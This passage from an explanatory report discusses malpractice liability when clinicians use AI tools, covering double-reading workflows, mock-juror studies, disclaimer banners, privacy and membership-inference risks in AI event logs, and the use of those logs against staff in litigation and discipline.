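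Liability may also depend on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment with 282 participants, also about a brain bleed that the AI flagged and the radiologist missed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Participants were significantly more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something.

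A hospital can prove that there were two readings only if its software saves the first before displaying the AI's answer. The same record would help the hospital measure over-reliance on the AI.

The broader pattern is less reassuring. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for standard or unusual care, and the patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American evidence as showing that jurors are more likely to blame physicians who reject AI advice. (In some countries court-appointed experts decide these cases, and they may judge differently.)

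If physicians believe this, a log that preserves every disagreement with the AI gives them a reason to agree with it. Dr. Okafor might report a doubtful flag as a bleed to protect herself, and a patient with a clot would then go without the drug she needs. The log would show that Dr. Okafor accepted the AI's advice, but not that she did so because she feared a lawsuit.

Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is in practice. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* describes an experiment that varied whether the AI's results would stay in the patient's file or be deleted. But the radiologists knew that no real patient could sue them, and the paper calls this its most important limitation.

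### Does a warning shift responsibility to the clinician?

*AI in clinical documentation* (2026), an opinion piece on KevinMD, describes how responsibility for AI text tends to shift to the clinician: the vendor disclaims it, the hospital deploys the tool, and the clinician signs. A banner that says "Review for accuracy before signing" seems to complete that shift.

Midwest Medical Edition's *Virtual Scribing* says that providers who sign a document are responsible for its content, however they produced it. The article supports telling readers that AI helped to write a note but advises against further disclaimers, which "offer no real protection" and may increase liability. Lawyers also advised against disclaimers about speech recognition errors, because they showed that the physician knew of the problem and hadn't fixed it.

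The banner on Dr. Varga's screen is therefore more useful as evidence than as a way to transfer responsibility. The hospital's lawyer could use the log to show that she saw it. Her lawyer could reply that she saw the same words on every draft, that they didn't tell her what was missing, and that a similar warning made no measurable difference in the trial with medical students.

A specific notice would weaken her legal position. If the screen had displayed "Based on 11 of 12 notes" with a link to the missing one, a jury might find it hard to forgive her for not clicking. But she would also have been much more likely to click, so the injury might not have happened. The hospital would be in the worst position if it knew that the tool never received night notes and still left the general banner in place. Its own log and safety reports could prove what it knew.

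No published court decision appears to have settled how much an AI banner changes anyone's share of the blame. The mock-juror experiments don't settle it either, because jurors learned how often the AI was wrong, but the experiments didn't test a warning on the radiologist's screen. Vendor contracts may matter more than banners. A hospital could ask the vendor to pay for harm from software defects, though a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get this.

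### Patient data in prompts and logs

The prompt for a discharge summary can contain diagnoses, medications and whatever staff wrote about the patient's drinking or family. A log that stores full prompts can therefore duplicate the most sensitive parts of the chart. A curious employee could read the log without opening the chart, and the EHR's access log would not record it.

The AI event log therefore needs an access log of its own. Noori and colleagues recommend the same protection that hospitals give their EHR databases, including encryption, coded identifiers in place of names, and access that depends on a person's job. A hospital might divide that access as follows:

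| Person | What they need | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reviewer | Full entry for the case under review | Other patients' entries |
| Engineer | Inputs, outputs and artifacts with coded identifiers | Names of patients and clinicians |
| Ward manager | Totals for the ward | Each clinician's override rate |
| Vendor | De-identified examples of faults | The rest of the log |

Storing pointers instead of text limits the damage if someone steals the log, but a row can still reveal sensitive information. For example, the entry "patient 4471, hospice screening, suitable" is enough to reveal that a patient was judged suitable for hospice care.

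Logs can also help an attacker find out whether a particular person's data was used to train the model, which is called a **membership inference attack**. Models often give higher confidence scores to records they were trained on. Suppose a hospital trained a model only on patients from its HIV clinic, and the attacker already has one man's age and blood results from another leak. If the model's confidence is 0.98 for this man and about 0.80 for similar patients, he was probably in the training data and therefore attended the clinic. A log with thousands of inputs and exact confidence scores gives the attacker plenty of similar patients for the comparison.

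In a **model extraction attack**, an attacker trains an imitation of the model on logged inputs and outputs. Reasoning text in the artifacts field makes this easier, and the logs may also reveal the vendor's instructions to the model. Noori and colleagues want technical safeguards and contracts that forbid reverse engineering. Storing confidence scores to one decimal place might also help, though it would make the log less useful for finding faults.

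The cited evidence for these attacks comes from research on other models, not from the MedLog pilots, so the risk to a hospital is hard to estimate. Improper lookups by staff, such as a nurse looking up her neighbour, are probably more common, and ordinary access controls deal with them better than any vendor contract.

### When the log becomes a record about staff

In a few minutes, a manager who can open the AI event log could calculate Dr. Varga's override rate and her average time before signing, even if the hospital did not build the log for that purpose.

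Lawyers already use access logs against individual staff. JD Supra's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Production* describes a lawsuit over a twin who died in the womb about 30 minutes before delivery. The nurse said she had watched the fetal heart monitor throughout her eight-hour shift, but the mother said she had seen the nurse only once or twice. The audit trail showed that the nurse had made most of her entries at the end of the shift. This gave the family's lawyer a reason to doubt her account, though late entries don't prove that she was away from the bedside.

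Discipline based on such figures could easily be unfair. Suppose a hospital with 200 physicians warns the 5% who sign AI drafts fastest each month. It will warn ten physicians every month, even if all 200 check their drafts properly. If the monthly ranking were random, a physician would have a 46% chance of at least one warning in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). A hospital that suspects a physician of signing without reading should check a sample of her notes before accusing her.

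Courts can also order companies to hand over performance records. In the UnitedHealth case, the patients wanted to know whether the company had given staff incentives to use nH Predict. The court refused to order the disciplinary records of every employee, but it did order documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about care after a hospital stay. A hospital that marks physicians down for overriding AI would create the same kind of document, and a patient's lawyer could use it to argue that the hospital had pressed physicians to accept bad advice.

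Noori and colleagues recognise that clinicians may worry about their professional autonomy. They advise hospitals to present MedLog as a tool for learning and to give clinicians strong representation in the bodies that govern it. Representation will probably address the worry better than how MedLog is presented, especially if those bodies can forbid hospitals from using override rates to discipline clinicians. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act also gives works councils, which are elected by staff, a say over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

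But a hospital's internal rule can't stop a court from ordering disclosure. Dr. Varga's comment in the feedback field, "Patient had reacted to ampicillin", helped the hospital find a fault in its drafting tool. Three years later, the patient's lawyer could read it to a jury as proof that the reaction was already in the chart. If her colleagues hear about that, the next one to notice a missing allergy may phone the IT department instead of reporting it in writing.
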